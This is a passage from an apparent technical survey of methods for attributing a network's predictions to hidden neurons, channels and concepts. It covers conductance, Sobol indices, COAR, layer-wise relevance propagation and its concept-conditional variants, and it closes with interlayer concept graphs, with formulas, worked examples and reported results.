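Internal influence, which Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, introduced, is the average gradient over a chosen set of inputs:

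$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

The distribution $P$ determines which inputs count. If $P$ puts all its weight on a single picture, $\chi_j$ is the gradient for that picture. If $P$ is uniform over all the faded versions of the picture, $\chi_j$ is the average gradient along the path.

Researchers can also choose which output to explain. For a photograph of a sports car, Leino and colleagues explained the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, and the most influential channel in a middle layer of VGG-16 corresponded to the car's hard top. When they explained the "sports car" score alone, the top two channels corresponded to the wheel and the side of the car, which convertibles also have.

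In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) object that an average gradient can have the wrong sign. Suppose a component's activation is the input times −1, and the output equals the activation. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The gradient of the output with respect to the component is +1 throughout, so internal influence is +1 although the component has lowered the output. This value correctly measures the output's sensitivity to the component, so it is a fault only if the score is supposed to measure contribution.

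Their own measure, conductance, also takes into account how far the component's activation moves:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For every pixel $i$, the formula multiplies the pixel's effect on the component by the component's effect on the score. In the example above, it gives −1. Like integrated gradients, conductance is complete, so the conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the change in the score from the baseline.

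In this form, computing conductance requires the gradient of every component with respect to every pixel. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) suggests this is slow because standard software is built to compute the gradients of one output with respect to many inputs, not of many outputs at once. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their main ablation test to 100 images because the computation was slow.

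Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the problem with the chain rule. Adding up the pixels' effects on a component simply gives the total change in its activation. If $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ of $n$ fading steps, then

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\big(x^{(k)}\big)\,\Big[a_j\big(x^{(k)}\big) - a_j\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big]$$

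At each step, we record the component's activation and its gradient, multiply the gradient by the change in activation since the previous step, and add the product to the total. Conductance is therefore integrated gradients on the hidden layer along a curved path. The path can double back because a component may become more active and then less active as the picture brightens.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also warn that activation×gradient can overestimate a component's contribution. Suppose a later unit outputs only the amount by which an activation exceeds 1. With an activation of 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so activation×gradient gives 1.1, eleven times the output. Conductance from a baseline of zero gives 0.1, as does ablation.

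It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring filters in an Inception network for each of 100 ImageNet images, ablated them one at a time and compared the drop in the class score with each method's scores. Activation×gradient had the highest correlation at 0.92, followed by conductance at 0.79, internal influence at 0.49 and plain activation at 0.07. They consider the test biased towards activation×gradient because ablating one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient. That's fair, but it also makes activation×gradient a good choice for estimating the effect of single ablations.

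Ablating filters cumulatively, starting with the highest conductance, changed the prediction after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters, and only three images needed more than ten. Ablating the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for only five of the 100 images. The comparison did not include activation×gradient.

Shrikumar and colleagues included a closely related method, gradient times difference from the reference. On a small network for handwritten digits, they simultaneously ablated the 10% of neurons whose values differed most from their values on a black image. They compared the resulting change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. The gradient method and conductance had practically the same errors in both layers tested, but the gradient method took 14 seconds and conductance took 564.

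Shrikumar and colleagues' most accurate method was DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron with a reference and distributes the difference by fixed rules. Its error was 8% lower than conductance's in the first layer and 43% lower in the second. But its scores depend on how a network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can get different explanations. Shrikumar and colleagues also caution that the gradient method may not do as well in other cases, because saturation can still make it fail.

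### Attribution in concept space

The same formulas work when the components are directions instead of neurons. Fel and colleagues use this to treat concept importance as ordinary attribution. For a single image, they approximate the activation as $a \approx uV^{\top}$, where $V$ is the concept dictionary and $u_i$ is the coefficient of concept $i$. The rest of the network, $g$, maps this reconstruction to the output $y = g(uV^{\top})$. Any attribution method designed for pixels can then score the coefficients $u_1, \dots, u_k$ by treating them as the inputs.

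Earlier concept methods had used only two estimators. ACE and ICE used the gradient $\partial y/\partial u_i$, and CRAFT used Sobol indices. Fel and colleagues adapted seven more from the pixel literature:

- Gradient×input multiplies $\partial y/\partial u_i$ by $u_i$.
- Integrated gradients follows the straight line from $u = 0$, which they approximate with 30 points.
- Occlusion sets $u_i$ to zero and measures the drop, so it is ablation under another name.
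- RISE multiplies the coefficients by random masks and averages the score over the masks that leave concept $i$ at full strength.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 30 noisy copies of $u$, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients instead.
- HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) switches concepts on and off at random and measures how strongly the output depends on each one's presence.

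They compared eight estimators on ResNet50 using concept versions of the deletion and insertion tests and a third test called μFidelity, which removes random sets of concepts and correlates the drop in the output with the sum of the removed concepts' scores. On all three tests, the scores were generally more faithful in later layers.

Fel and colleagues proved which estimators are best for the next-to-last layer. The class score there is a weighted sum of activations, so it is also a weighted sum of concepts, $y = \sum_i u_i w_i + b$, where $u_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ and $w_i$ is the effect of one unit of it. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give exactly $u_i w_i$. RISE gives half of that plus a constant shared by all concepts, so it ranks them identically. Any estimator that ranks concepts by $u_i w_i$, including these four, is optimal for deletion and insertion.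 These four also reach a correlation of 1 on μFidelity.

The plain gradient gives only $w_i$, so it can rank a concept first even if that concept contributes little, as with the two investments in Ancona and colleagues' example. SmoothGrad has the same problem. VarGrad gives zero for every concept because the gradient of a linear function is constant.

The proof assumes that the last step is linear, the baseline is zero and $y$ is the score before it is converted to a probability. It seems to show mainly that scoring is easy in this layer, since the leading methods all compute the same thing. In earlier layers they can disagree, as the saturation example shows, so the choice of method there has to be based on experiments. Fel and colleagues went on to use integrated gradients.

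In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) chose integrated gradients because of its results on these tests. They scale the reconstruction of a whole ResNet50 layer from zero to full strength and integrate the gradient for each concept at each position over that range. They then sum over positions to get the concept's relevance for a class.

### Sobol indices

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, had moved away from gradients because they are noisy, and noisier the further the layer is from the output. They borrowed the total Sobol index from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. The method draws a list $M$ of random numbers between 0 and 1, one per concept, multiplies each concept's coefficient by its number and records the class score. After many draws, concept $i$ gets

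$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except the one for concept $i$. The numerator is the variance that remains when only concept $i$ changes, averaged over many settings of the others. Dividing by the total variance gives the share of the score's variation that involves concept $i$, either alone or in combination with other concepts.

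In the saturation example, each component has a total Sobol index of 0.6. The indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two components.

A Sobol index is based on variance, which can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score. In the linear last layer it is proportional to $(u_i w_i)^2$, so a concept contributing −3 points ranks above one contributing +2. A deletion test that removed concepts in that order would start by raising the score. This is why Sobol indices are not on the list of provably optimal methods.

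*Sparks of Explainability* reports that Sobol indices gave better deletion and insertion results than the plain gradient on more than 100,000 images, and *FACE* (2025), a later method for finding concepts, still uses them. In one of the CRAFT paper's examples, ResNet50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow from a driveway.

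### Fitting a model to random ablations

The method of Shah and colleagues, COAR (component attribution via regression), also changes many components at once, but it works on the original network's filters and weights. For one image, COAR ablates a random subset of the components and records the output, and then repeats this many thousands of times with new subsets. Linear regression then finds the weights $w_j$ that best predict the output from the components that remain:

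$$y(C') \approx b + \sum_{j \notin C'} w_j$$

Here $C'$ is the ablated subset and $w_j$ is component $j$'s relevance. The output is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

Shah and colleagues tested the scores by ablating new random subsets of components and measuring the correlation between predicted and actual outputs. For ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters ablated, COAR reached 0.65 and the best alternative, single ablation, reached 0.34. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations on all three image classifiers, including a vision transformer with 82,944 components. The test resembles COAR's training data, which gives COAR an advantage. But on a smaller network, its correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of ablated filters rose from 10% to 15%, so its accuracy does not depend on one exact share.

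A COAR score is a component's average effect when some of the other components are also missing, so it depends on the ablation rate, the fraction of components removed. In the saturation example, suppose each component is absent 5% of the time, independently of the other. The network's output is always 1 when $a_1$ is present, and it averages 0.95 when $a_1$ is absent, because it drops to 0 only if $a_2$ is absent too. The COAR score of $a_1$ is therefore 0.05, and at an ablation rate of 50% it would be 0.5. A low rate keeps the network close to normal, but it makes components that can replace each other look unimportant.

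The main drawback is the compute required. The table shows how many passes each method needs to score all $N$ components on one image, and the scores it gives the components in the saturation example.

| Method | Passes per image | Relevance of each component |
|---|---|---|
| Activation×gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Single ablation | $N + 1$ forward | 0 |
| Integrated gradients on the layer, $n$ steps | about $n$ forward and $n$ backward, after the chosen layer only | 0.5 |
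| Conductance, $n$ steps | about $n$ forward and $n$ backward | 0.5, if both activations rise evenly together |
| Total Sobol index | many forward, more with each added component | 0.6 |
| COAR | 100,000 forward for ResNet-50 | 0.05 at a 5% ablation rate |

For ResNet-50, COAR needs more than four times as many passes as ablating every filter separately. However, Shah and colleagues report that it still beat the alternatives even with two to five times fewer samples.

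The scores can also help correct individual mistakes. ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen "keyboard". Ablating three of its 22,720 filters, chosen by comparing their scores on this picture with their scores on random pictures, corrected the label and left the average margin on other images unchanged. The same procedure could fix every error in the ImageNet validation set, one at a time, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. Correcting the pen's label doesn't prove that those three filters caused the mistake, since ablating others might have corrected it as well.

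## Relevance propagation restricted to one component

A relevance score for a hidden component does not show which pixels contributed to it. A channel that responds to red spots may contribute to the prediction of a bird species because of the bird's head, its tail or a flower in the background. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method from 2015, scores both hidden components and pixels in one backward pass. It divides the class score among the neurons of the last hidden layer, divides their shares among the neurons of the layer before, and continues until it reaches the pixels. If we propagate only one channel's share, we get a heatmap for that channel.

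### The propagation rule

Take a neuron $j$ that adds up its weighted inputs. Input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$, so it contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to the sum $z_j$. If the neuron has relevance $R_j$, LRP gives each input a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

For example, a neuron with a relevance of 8 and input contributions of 3, 2 and −1 passes back 6, 4 and −2. An input usually feeds many neurons, so its relevance $R_i$ is the sum of the shares they pass back to it. A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. The pass starts from the score of the class being explained, with all other class scores set to zero.

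The shares $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. The relevances in any layer therefore add up to the class score, and a channel with a relevance of 3 accounts for 3 points of it.

LRP produces the hidden relevances as a by-product of computing those of the pixels. A channel's relevance is again the sum of the relevances at its positions. In 2019, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* scored a transformer's attention heads by stopping LRP at a hidden layer. According to Achtibat and colleagues, however, most researchers ignored the hidden scores, because a neuron's score explains little if nobody can interpret the neuron.

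Conservation does not guarantee that the components' relevances add up to the score. Many neurons add a constant, called a bias, to their sum, and this bias receives a share of the relevance but has no inputs to pass it on to. In the earlier example where a dog's head or its body was enough for the full score, the entire score of 1 comes from a bias. LRP therefore gives both components a relevance of 0, as activation×gradient does.

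This agreement arises because $a_j = z_j$ in an active ReLU neuron, so the rule becomes $R_i/a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,R_j/a_j$. This is the chain rule with $R/a$ in place of the gradient. In a ReLU network, the basic rule is therefore equivalent to activation×gradient, apart from small numerical adjustments. Unlike activation×gradient, LRP allows the rule to be changed in layers where gradients are noisy.

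### Masking the backward pass

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, adds one step to LRP. The pass runs from the class score to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every unselected channel to zero, and then continues to the pixels:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\mid\theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j\,R_j(x\mid\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of conditions, such as the class "dog" and the channel "fur", and $\delta_j$ is 1 for neurons in a selected channel and 0 for the others. In layers without a condition, $\delta_j$ is 1 everywhere. The mask keeps every position in a selected channel, so the result shows where in the image the channel's relevance came from.

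Suppose an image has two pixels and the "dog" score is 8, of which the "fur" component contributes 6 and the "eye" component contributes 2. Fur has an activation of 2. Pixel 1 supplies 1.5 of that activation and pixel 2 supplies 0.5, so they get 4.5 and 1.5 of fur's 6 points. Pixel 2 supplies all of eye's activation, so it gets all 2 of eye's points.

| Heatmap | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
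| CRP for "fur" | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| CRP for "eye" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary LRP | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8 |

Ordinary LRP shows only the sum of the two conditional maps, and we can't recover the individual maps from it. The heatmap would be the same if a fur component contributed 4.5 points, all from pixel 1, and an eye component contributed 3.5, all from pixel 2.

In a photograph of a dog examined by Achtibat and colleagues, fur contributed more to the "dog" score than the eye did, but the eye stood out more in the ordinary heatmap because its relevance was concentrated in a smaller area. If fur's 6 points are spread over 600 pixels, each pixel gets 0.01, while if the eye's 2 points are spread over 20 pixels, each gets 0.1 and looks ten times as strong. The map for "snout" also put relevance on the eye, making the eye stand out even more.

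Conditions can be combined. Selecting two channels in the same layer gives the sum of their maps, while selecting one channel in each of two layers keeps only the relevance that passed through both. Channels can also be ranked by their relevance to a region, by adding up each channel's conditional map inside it. In a photograph of a white stork, the top three channels for the beak all responded to red or orange, and the top three for the wing responded to textures such as parallel lines.

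Ranking the channels takes only the ordinary LRP pass, but each conditional map needs its own backward pass through the layers below. Computing the maps for all 512 channels of one VGG-16 layer still took just 8 seconds on a single graphics card.

### The Northern Flicker explained

The photograph of the Northern Flicker illustrates a finished CRP explanation. Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier, a ResNet34 (a smaller relative of ResNet50), on 200 bird species. It reached 76% accuracy on test images.

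They ran LRP for the class "Northern Flicker" and ranked the channels of one middle layer by relevance. They computed conditional heatmaps for the top channels. For each of these channels, they also collected reference images in which it was especially relevant, then used those images to name it.

| Channel | Name | Location in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 210 and 130 | Dots | Torso |
| 10 | Red spot | Head, and a red stripe in the tail feathers |
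| 187 | Black eyes | Head |
| 19 | Elongated dots and stripes | Wings |

The network therefore predicted "Northern Flicker" mainly because of the dotted plumage, though the red marks, dark eye and patterned wings also contributed. The ordinary heatmap had highlighted the head, presumably because the evidence there was concentrated in a small area, as with the dog's eye. The reference images for channel 10 were all red, and those for channel 187 showed only black or brown eyes, so colour was an important cue.

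This account is still partial because it covers a handful of channels in one layer. Achtibat and colleagues found that, across 250 random images, an average of 58 of the 512 channels in a late VGG-16 layer were needed per image to cover 85% of the relevance in favour of the prediction. In one photograph of a tabby cat, the most relevant channel had only 5.8% of the total.

Other explanations are harder to read. For a koala, four of the top five channels were located on the face, but it was not obvious what each detected there. An explanation can also be clear but worrying. VGG-16 correctly labelled a photograph of a man standing in water "swimming trunks", but its top five channels in the layer examined represented the water and his upper body, skin and hair, not the trunks.

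### A user study with a black border

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people notice a spurious feature. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 classifiers. For the first, only the training images of 30 random classes had a thick black border, so the border helped to predict the label. For the second, every training image had the border, so it didn't help. Cropping the border out of the pictures used in the study lowered the class score by an average of 31.2% for the first classifier and 0.3% for the second, so the researchers knew in each case whether the border mattered.

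The study recruited 125 workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 for each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, half from each classifier, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations. One of the methods, SHAP, estimates the contribution of image regions by covering them in many combinations.

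| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

When the border affected the prediction, participants with CRP recognised this 89.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for Grad-CAM. When the border had no effect, they correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time, compared with 52.6% for Grad-CAM, so even with CRP they wrongly blamed it in more than a quarter of these cases.

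CRP scored lowest for clarity, although its gap to Grad-CAM was well within the margin of error. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that some participants may have found the amount of information overwhelming. Participants were most confident when using integrated gradients, but their accuracy was close to guessing, so confidence is a poor measure of whether an explanation has helped people.

The 24-point gap between CRP and LRP is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the conditional heatmaps. People in the CRP group also saw reference images and a suggested name for each channel, which a captioning program generated and the researchers edited where necessary. The names alone might account for part of the gain. Participants also knew in advance which artifact to look for, whereas someone checking a real classifier usually does not. The study is therefore evidence that the combination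 of heatmaps, reference images and names helps people check a known suspicion, but weaker evidence that it helps them find unexpected problems.

### Detection and segmentation

A classifier's output gives LRP an obvious starting point, but segmentation models and object detectors return more than one score per class. A segmentation model labels every pixel, and an object detector returns many boxes, each with its own class scores. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat et al., 2022) extends CRP to both kinds of model under the name L-CRP.

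For a detector, L-CRP starts from the class score of one chosen box. For segmentation, it starts with a relevance of 1 at each pixel where the chosen class has the highest score, and 0 elsewhere. A researcher can narrow these pixels further, for example to the wheels of a bus. The rest of the pass is the same as in CRP.

Ordinary heatmaps are even less informative here than in classification, because they often just resemble the predicted mask. Conditional maps can show whether a channel uses the object or its surroundings. Dreyer and colleagues define a channel's context score as the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object, averaged over many images. If 3 of 4 units of positive relevance fall outside the object in one image, that image's score is 0.75.

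They checked the scores by replacing the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measuring how much each channel's relevance changed. Across four models, the correlation between this change and the L-CRP context score ranged from 0.55 to 0.80. Context scores based on activation maps correlated only slightly less well, at 0.50 to 0.71, but they greatly overestimated the use of context, with a typical error of 0.40 compared with 0.17 for L-CRP. For instance, in a picture with several giraffes, a channel for spotted skin activates on all of them, so when explaining the detection of one giraffe, activation maps count the others as context.

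The method also exposed a spurious feature in the object detector YOLOv6, whose frisbee detections relied partly on channels that respond to dogs. When Dreyer and colleagues edited the dog out of a picture, the model no longer detected the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. Zeroing the channels gives more specific evidence than editing a picture, which can change other things too, but the 6% drop suggests that those channels contributed only a small part of the frisbee score.

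In a similar test with people and surfboards, removing "person" channels affected surfboard detections more than removing "surfboard" channels affected person detections. This fits the training data, in which 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard.

### Choosing a propagation rule

All these explanations also depend on the propagation rule. The basic rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a neuron has contributions of 100 and −99, which sum to 1, the rule turns a relevance of 1 into relevances of 100 and −99. In a deep network, this can happen many times and make the heatmap noisy. Dreyer and colleagues describe four alternatives, which the table applies to this neuron. The formulas are for a positive sum, and $z^+$ means that negative contributions count as zero.

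| Rule | Share of input $i$ | Relevance of the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε, with a tiny ε to avoid dividing by zero | $z_{ij}/(z_j+\varepsilon)$ | 100 and −99 |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 0.25 | $(z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+)/(z_j+\gamma\sum_i z_{ij}^+)$ | 4.8 and −3.8 |
| LRP-z⁺ | $z_{ij}^+/\sum_i z_{ij}^+$ | 1 and 0 |
| LRP-♭ ("flat") | 1 / number of inputs | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance, apart from the small amount that ε absorbs, so we can't use conservation to decide which rule is right. The rules differ even on whether the second input counts against the class.

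For VGG-16 and the ResNets, Achtibat and colleagues used LRP-♭, which smooths the heatmap, in the first convolutional layer, LRP-z⁺ in the other convolutional layers, and LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output. With this combination, negative relevance can arise in the fully connected layers, which is how a keyboard channel could count against "remote control". But if an early channel lowers the score by suppressing a useful later channel, LRP-z⁺ gives it no negative relevance.

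Dreyer and colleagues compared the rules on their four models. They ran the deletion test on channels and scored it so that a higher number means a more faithful ranking. They also measured the share of channels needed to cover 80% of all relevance, to show how much a person would have to study. The table gives the faithfulness score first and this share second.

| Method | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
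|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z⁺ | 4.57 / 27% | 2.52 / 43% | 1.85 / 53% | 1.20 / 22% |
| LRP-γ | 4.90 / 22% | 2.78 / 34% | 2.02 / 42% | 1.34 / 18% |
| LRP-ε | 4.32 / 27% | 3.24 / 38% | 2.39 / 35% | 1.45 / 23% |
| Plain gradient | 4.81 / 33% | 3.66 / 43% | 1.81 / 37% | 1.09 / 27% |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 / 61% | 2.10 / 63% | 1.46 / 68% | 0.83 / 44% |

Relevance beat activation on all four models, but no single rule was the most faithful on every one. LRP-ε did best on both YOLO detectors, but its scores varied 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as those of LRP-z⁺ between images of the same class. Dreyer and colleagues consider LRP-γ a good compromise, but they used LRP-z⁺ for most of their heatmaps because it gives the least noise. The maps that are easiest to read may therefore not come from the most faithful rule.

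Before running LRP, Dreyer and colleagues merged each batch normalisation layer, which rescales activations, into the layer before it where possible. Merging does not change the function the network computes, but it can change the relevances.

### Attention layers

Transformers need new rules because the basic rule assumes fixed weights. In self-attention, the network multiplies each token's values by attention weights computed from the same image, so both factors in the product change with the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons for unreliable explanations. Its method treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. This is stable, but it gives no relevance to the parts of the network that compute the attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer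 Language Models* (2025) adds that early implementations also skipped the feed-forward blocks, whose neurons are obvious candidates for latent components.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. If an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 contribute 2 points to the score, each gets 1. Relevance passes unchanged through the normalisation step. For softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores $x_i$ into attention weights $s_i$, they derive

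$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

By design, this rule does not strictly conserve relevance. Softmax returns equal positive weights even if all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias. Two earlier methods that assign all the relevance to the inputs can assign some to an input of zero, and the next backward step then divides by that zero. In one language-model example, this produced relevances of up to 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

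Achtibat and colleagues ran the deletion test on the image twice using ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer, removing the most relevant parts first in one run and the least relevant first in the other. The score is the area between the two output curves, so higher is better.

| Method | Score on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP, with LRP-γ | 6.19 |
| 2022 method, with LRP-γ | 6.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
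| 2022 method, with LRP-ε | 2.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement over the 2022 method came from LRP-γ, which raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06. The new attention rules added only 0.13. They made a larger difference in language models, where LRP-γ was not needed. The value of γ has to suit the model and dataset, and a poor choice could lower the score by more than the attention rules raise it.

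More recent work addresses other gaps. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions for transformers violate conservation because they ignore the positional encoding, which represents each token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tackles the practical problem of adapting LRP to each new architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients.

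AttnLRP also yields relevances for hidden neurons. With its software library, LXT, a researcher can compute them at any layer by multiplying activations by the modified gradients (*Latent Feature Attribution*). But the paper's image tests evaluated only input relevances, and its demonstration with hidden neurons used the language model Phi-1.5. The model completed a prompt about where ice bears live with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons responded to text about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, the result doesn't show how much the "cold" neuron mattered to the original answer.

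## Tracing influence between components in different layers

A list of relevant channels shows which components contributed to a prediction, but not how the network computed them. A channel for red spots, for example, must get its input from simpler channels in earlier layers. Attribution methods can trace this step too, because they only need a number to explain, which can be the value of a hidden component instead of a class score. We can score the components of one layer by their contribution to a component in a later layer. Repeating this for many pairs gives a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are attribution scores.

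An edge can measure either how much the earlier component contributed to the later one's activation, or how much of the later one's relevance for a class passed through the earlier one. If the later component is strongly active but irrelevant to the class, its activation-based edges can be large while its relevance-based edges are all close to zero.

### Splitting one channel's relevance

CRP builds its edges from the amounts of relevance that neurons pass back to their inputs. To get the edge between channel $i$ and channel $j$ in the next layer, Achtibat and colleagues add up these amounts over all positions in both channels:

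$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_{u,v}\sum_{p,q} R_{(u,v,i)\leftarrow(p,q,j)}$$

Here $(p,q)$ is a position in the later channel and $(u,v)$ is a position in the earlier one. Computing this takes one step of the backward pass with only channel $j$ selected. Since LRP conserves relevance, we can read the edges as percentages. If channel $j$ has a relevance of 4 and passes 1 of it to channel $i$, $i$ accounts for 25% of $j$'s relevance.

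Achtibat and colleagues call the result a concept composition graph. In their example, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a bee eater, a colourful bird, using a channel they named "animal on branch" (channel 102 in the last convolutional layer). Starting from this channel, they followed the two strongest edges at each step through the two layers below. Some of the channels they reached respond to the branch ("wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby") and others to the plumage ("colorful feathers" and "colorful threads"). "Animal on branch" therefore seems to combine a horizontal structure with something feathery, thread-like or furry.

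These edges apply to only one photograph. In a photograph of a squirrel on a branch, the same channel might respond mainly because of fur, which would produce a different graph. The graph also has no negative edges for earlier channels that suppress "animal on branch", because LRP-z⁺ ignores negative contributions.

Tracing further down takes more backward passes, because after two steps the relevance that passed through "colorful feathers" has mixed with relevance from every other channel in between. To find out which lower channels contribute to "colorful feathers", a researcher needs another pass that selects both that channel and channel 102.

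### Graphs for a whole class

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) builds one graph for a class instead of one for each image. It takes a set of images of that class and divides each one into regions with similar activations, beginning at the deepest chosen layer and splitting the regions further in each shallower one. It then cuts out each region, blacks out its surroundings and passes it through the network. Finally, it clusters the resulting activations in each layer and uses each cluster's centre as a node.

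For the edges, they first compute a concept activation vector for the earlier concept, using its regions as the examples. For each region $x$ that belongs to the later concept, they then calculate whether a small step along this vector would move the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre. If $S(x)$ is the rate of approach, the edge weight is

$$e = \frac{\text{number of regions with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of regions}}$$

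In a graph of VGG-16 for the class "tow truck", concepts for wheels and patches of asphalt in one layer feed a "wheel on the road" concept in the next. Such graphs can also be used to compare networks. In three networks that Kowal and colleagues analysed at every layer, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through the network, and fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background.

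Kowal and colleagues checked the edges by averaging their weights along all paths from a concept to the class. Concepts with stronger paths tended to have higher class scores when the network was given only their image regions. This is evidence that the edges are right on average, but it doesn't test whether a particular edge is right for a particular image.

An edge weight of this kind leaves out several things about single images, including the size of the effect, because the formula counts only signs. The table shows two hypothetical edges, each measured on ten regions.

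| Effect on the ten regions | Edge weight | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 on nine, −5 on one | 0.9 | −0.41 |
| +4 on four, −0.1 on six | 0.4 | 1.54 |

The edge with the higher weight has a negative average effect. Using averages as weights would fix this, but it wouldn't show that the second edge matters only for four of the ten regions. This is a realistic concern because a class can be a mixture. In the last layer of another network, GoogLeNet, Kowal and colleagues found separate concepts for blue jays and other jays within the class "jay".

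The weight measures the effect of adding slightly more of the earlier concept, whether or not that concept was present, so "asphalt" could have a strong edge to "wheel on the road" even in a region with no asphalt. Paths are even harder to interpret. If the edge from A to B is strong because of half the images and the edge from B to C is strong because of the other half, the graph shows a path from A to C that the network may not have used on any image.

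Kowal and colleagues investigated a single mistake, a photograph of a tricycle that ResNet50 labelled "rickshaw". They built graphs for both classes and checked which graph's concepts each region of the photograph was closest to. The wheels and handlebar matched tricycle concepts, but the collapsible hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers onwards. They conclude that the hood and background may have caused the error. Their evidence is that these regions resemble rickshaw concepts, since the graphs' edges describe the two classes rather than this photograph.

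Class graphs are also slow to build. One with four layers took 15 minutes on average on a single graphics card, and one with every layer took 36 hours.

### Edges between shared concepts on one image

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) build an Interlayer Concept Graph, which combines a concept dictionary for the whole dataset with edges for a single image. They collect 50,000 activation vectors per layer, one from each image, favoring positions that contribute more to the output. They then cluster these vectors with a version of k-means that repeatedly splits clusters in two, producing eight times as many concepts as the layer has channels.

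To explain an image, the method writes the activation vector at each position as a sum of a few cluster centres, using a regression that penalises large coefficients. A position can therefore contain several concepts, whereas plain k-means assigns each position to a single cluster. The concepts that contribute most to the class score become the nodes, and each has a map of the pixels responsible for it.

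Kim and colleagues chose k-means because it had the lowest reconstruction error in six of the eight ResNet50 layers they report. Its error was still large, at 37% to 69% of the activation vector's length. In the same six layers, the error of their sparse autoencoders was above 100%, which is worse than replacing every activation with zero. Those autoencoders may have trained badly, so the comparison is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

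To calculate an edge, Kim and colleagues cut out the part of the network between the two layers and feed it the reconstructed activations of the earlier layer. They then measure how well the output lines up with the later concept $v_t$:

$$S = \sum_i u_{it}\,\cos(\tilde{x}_i, v_t)$$

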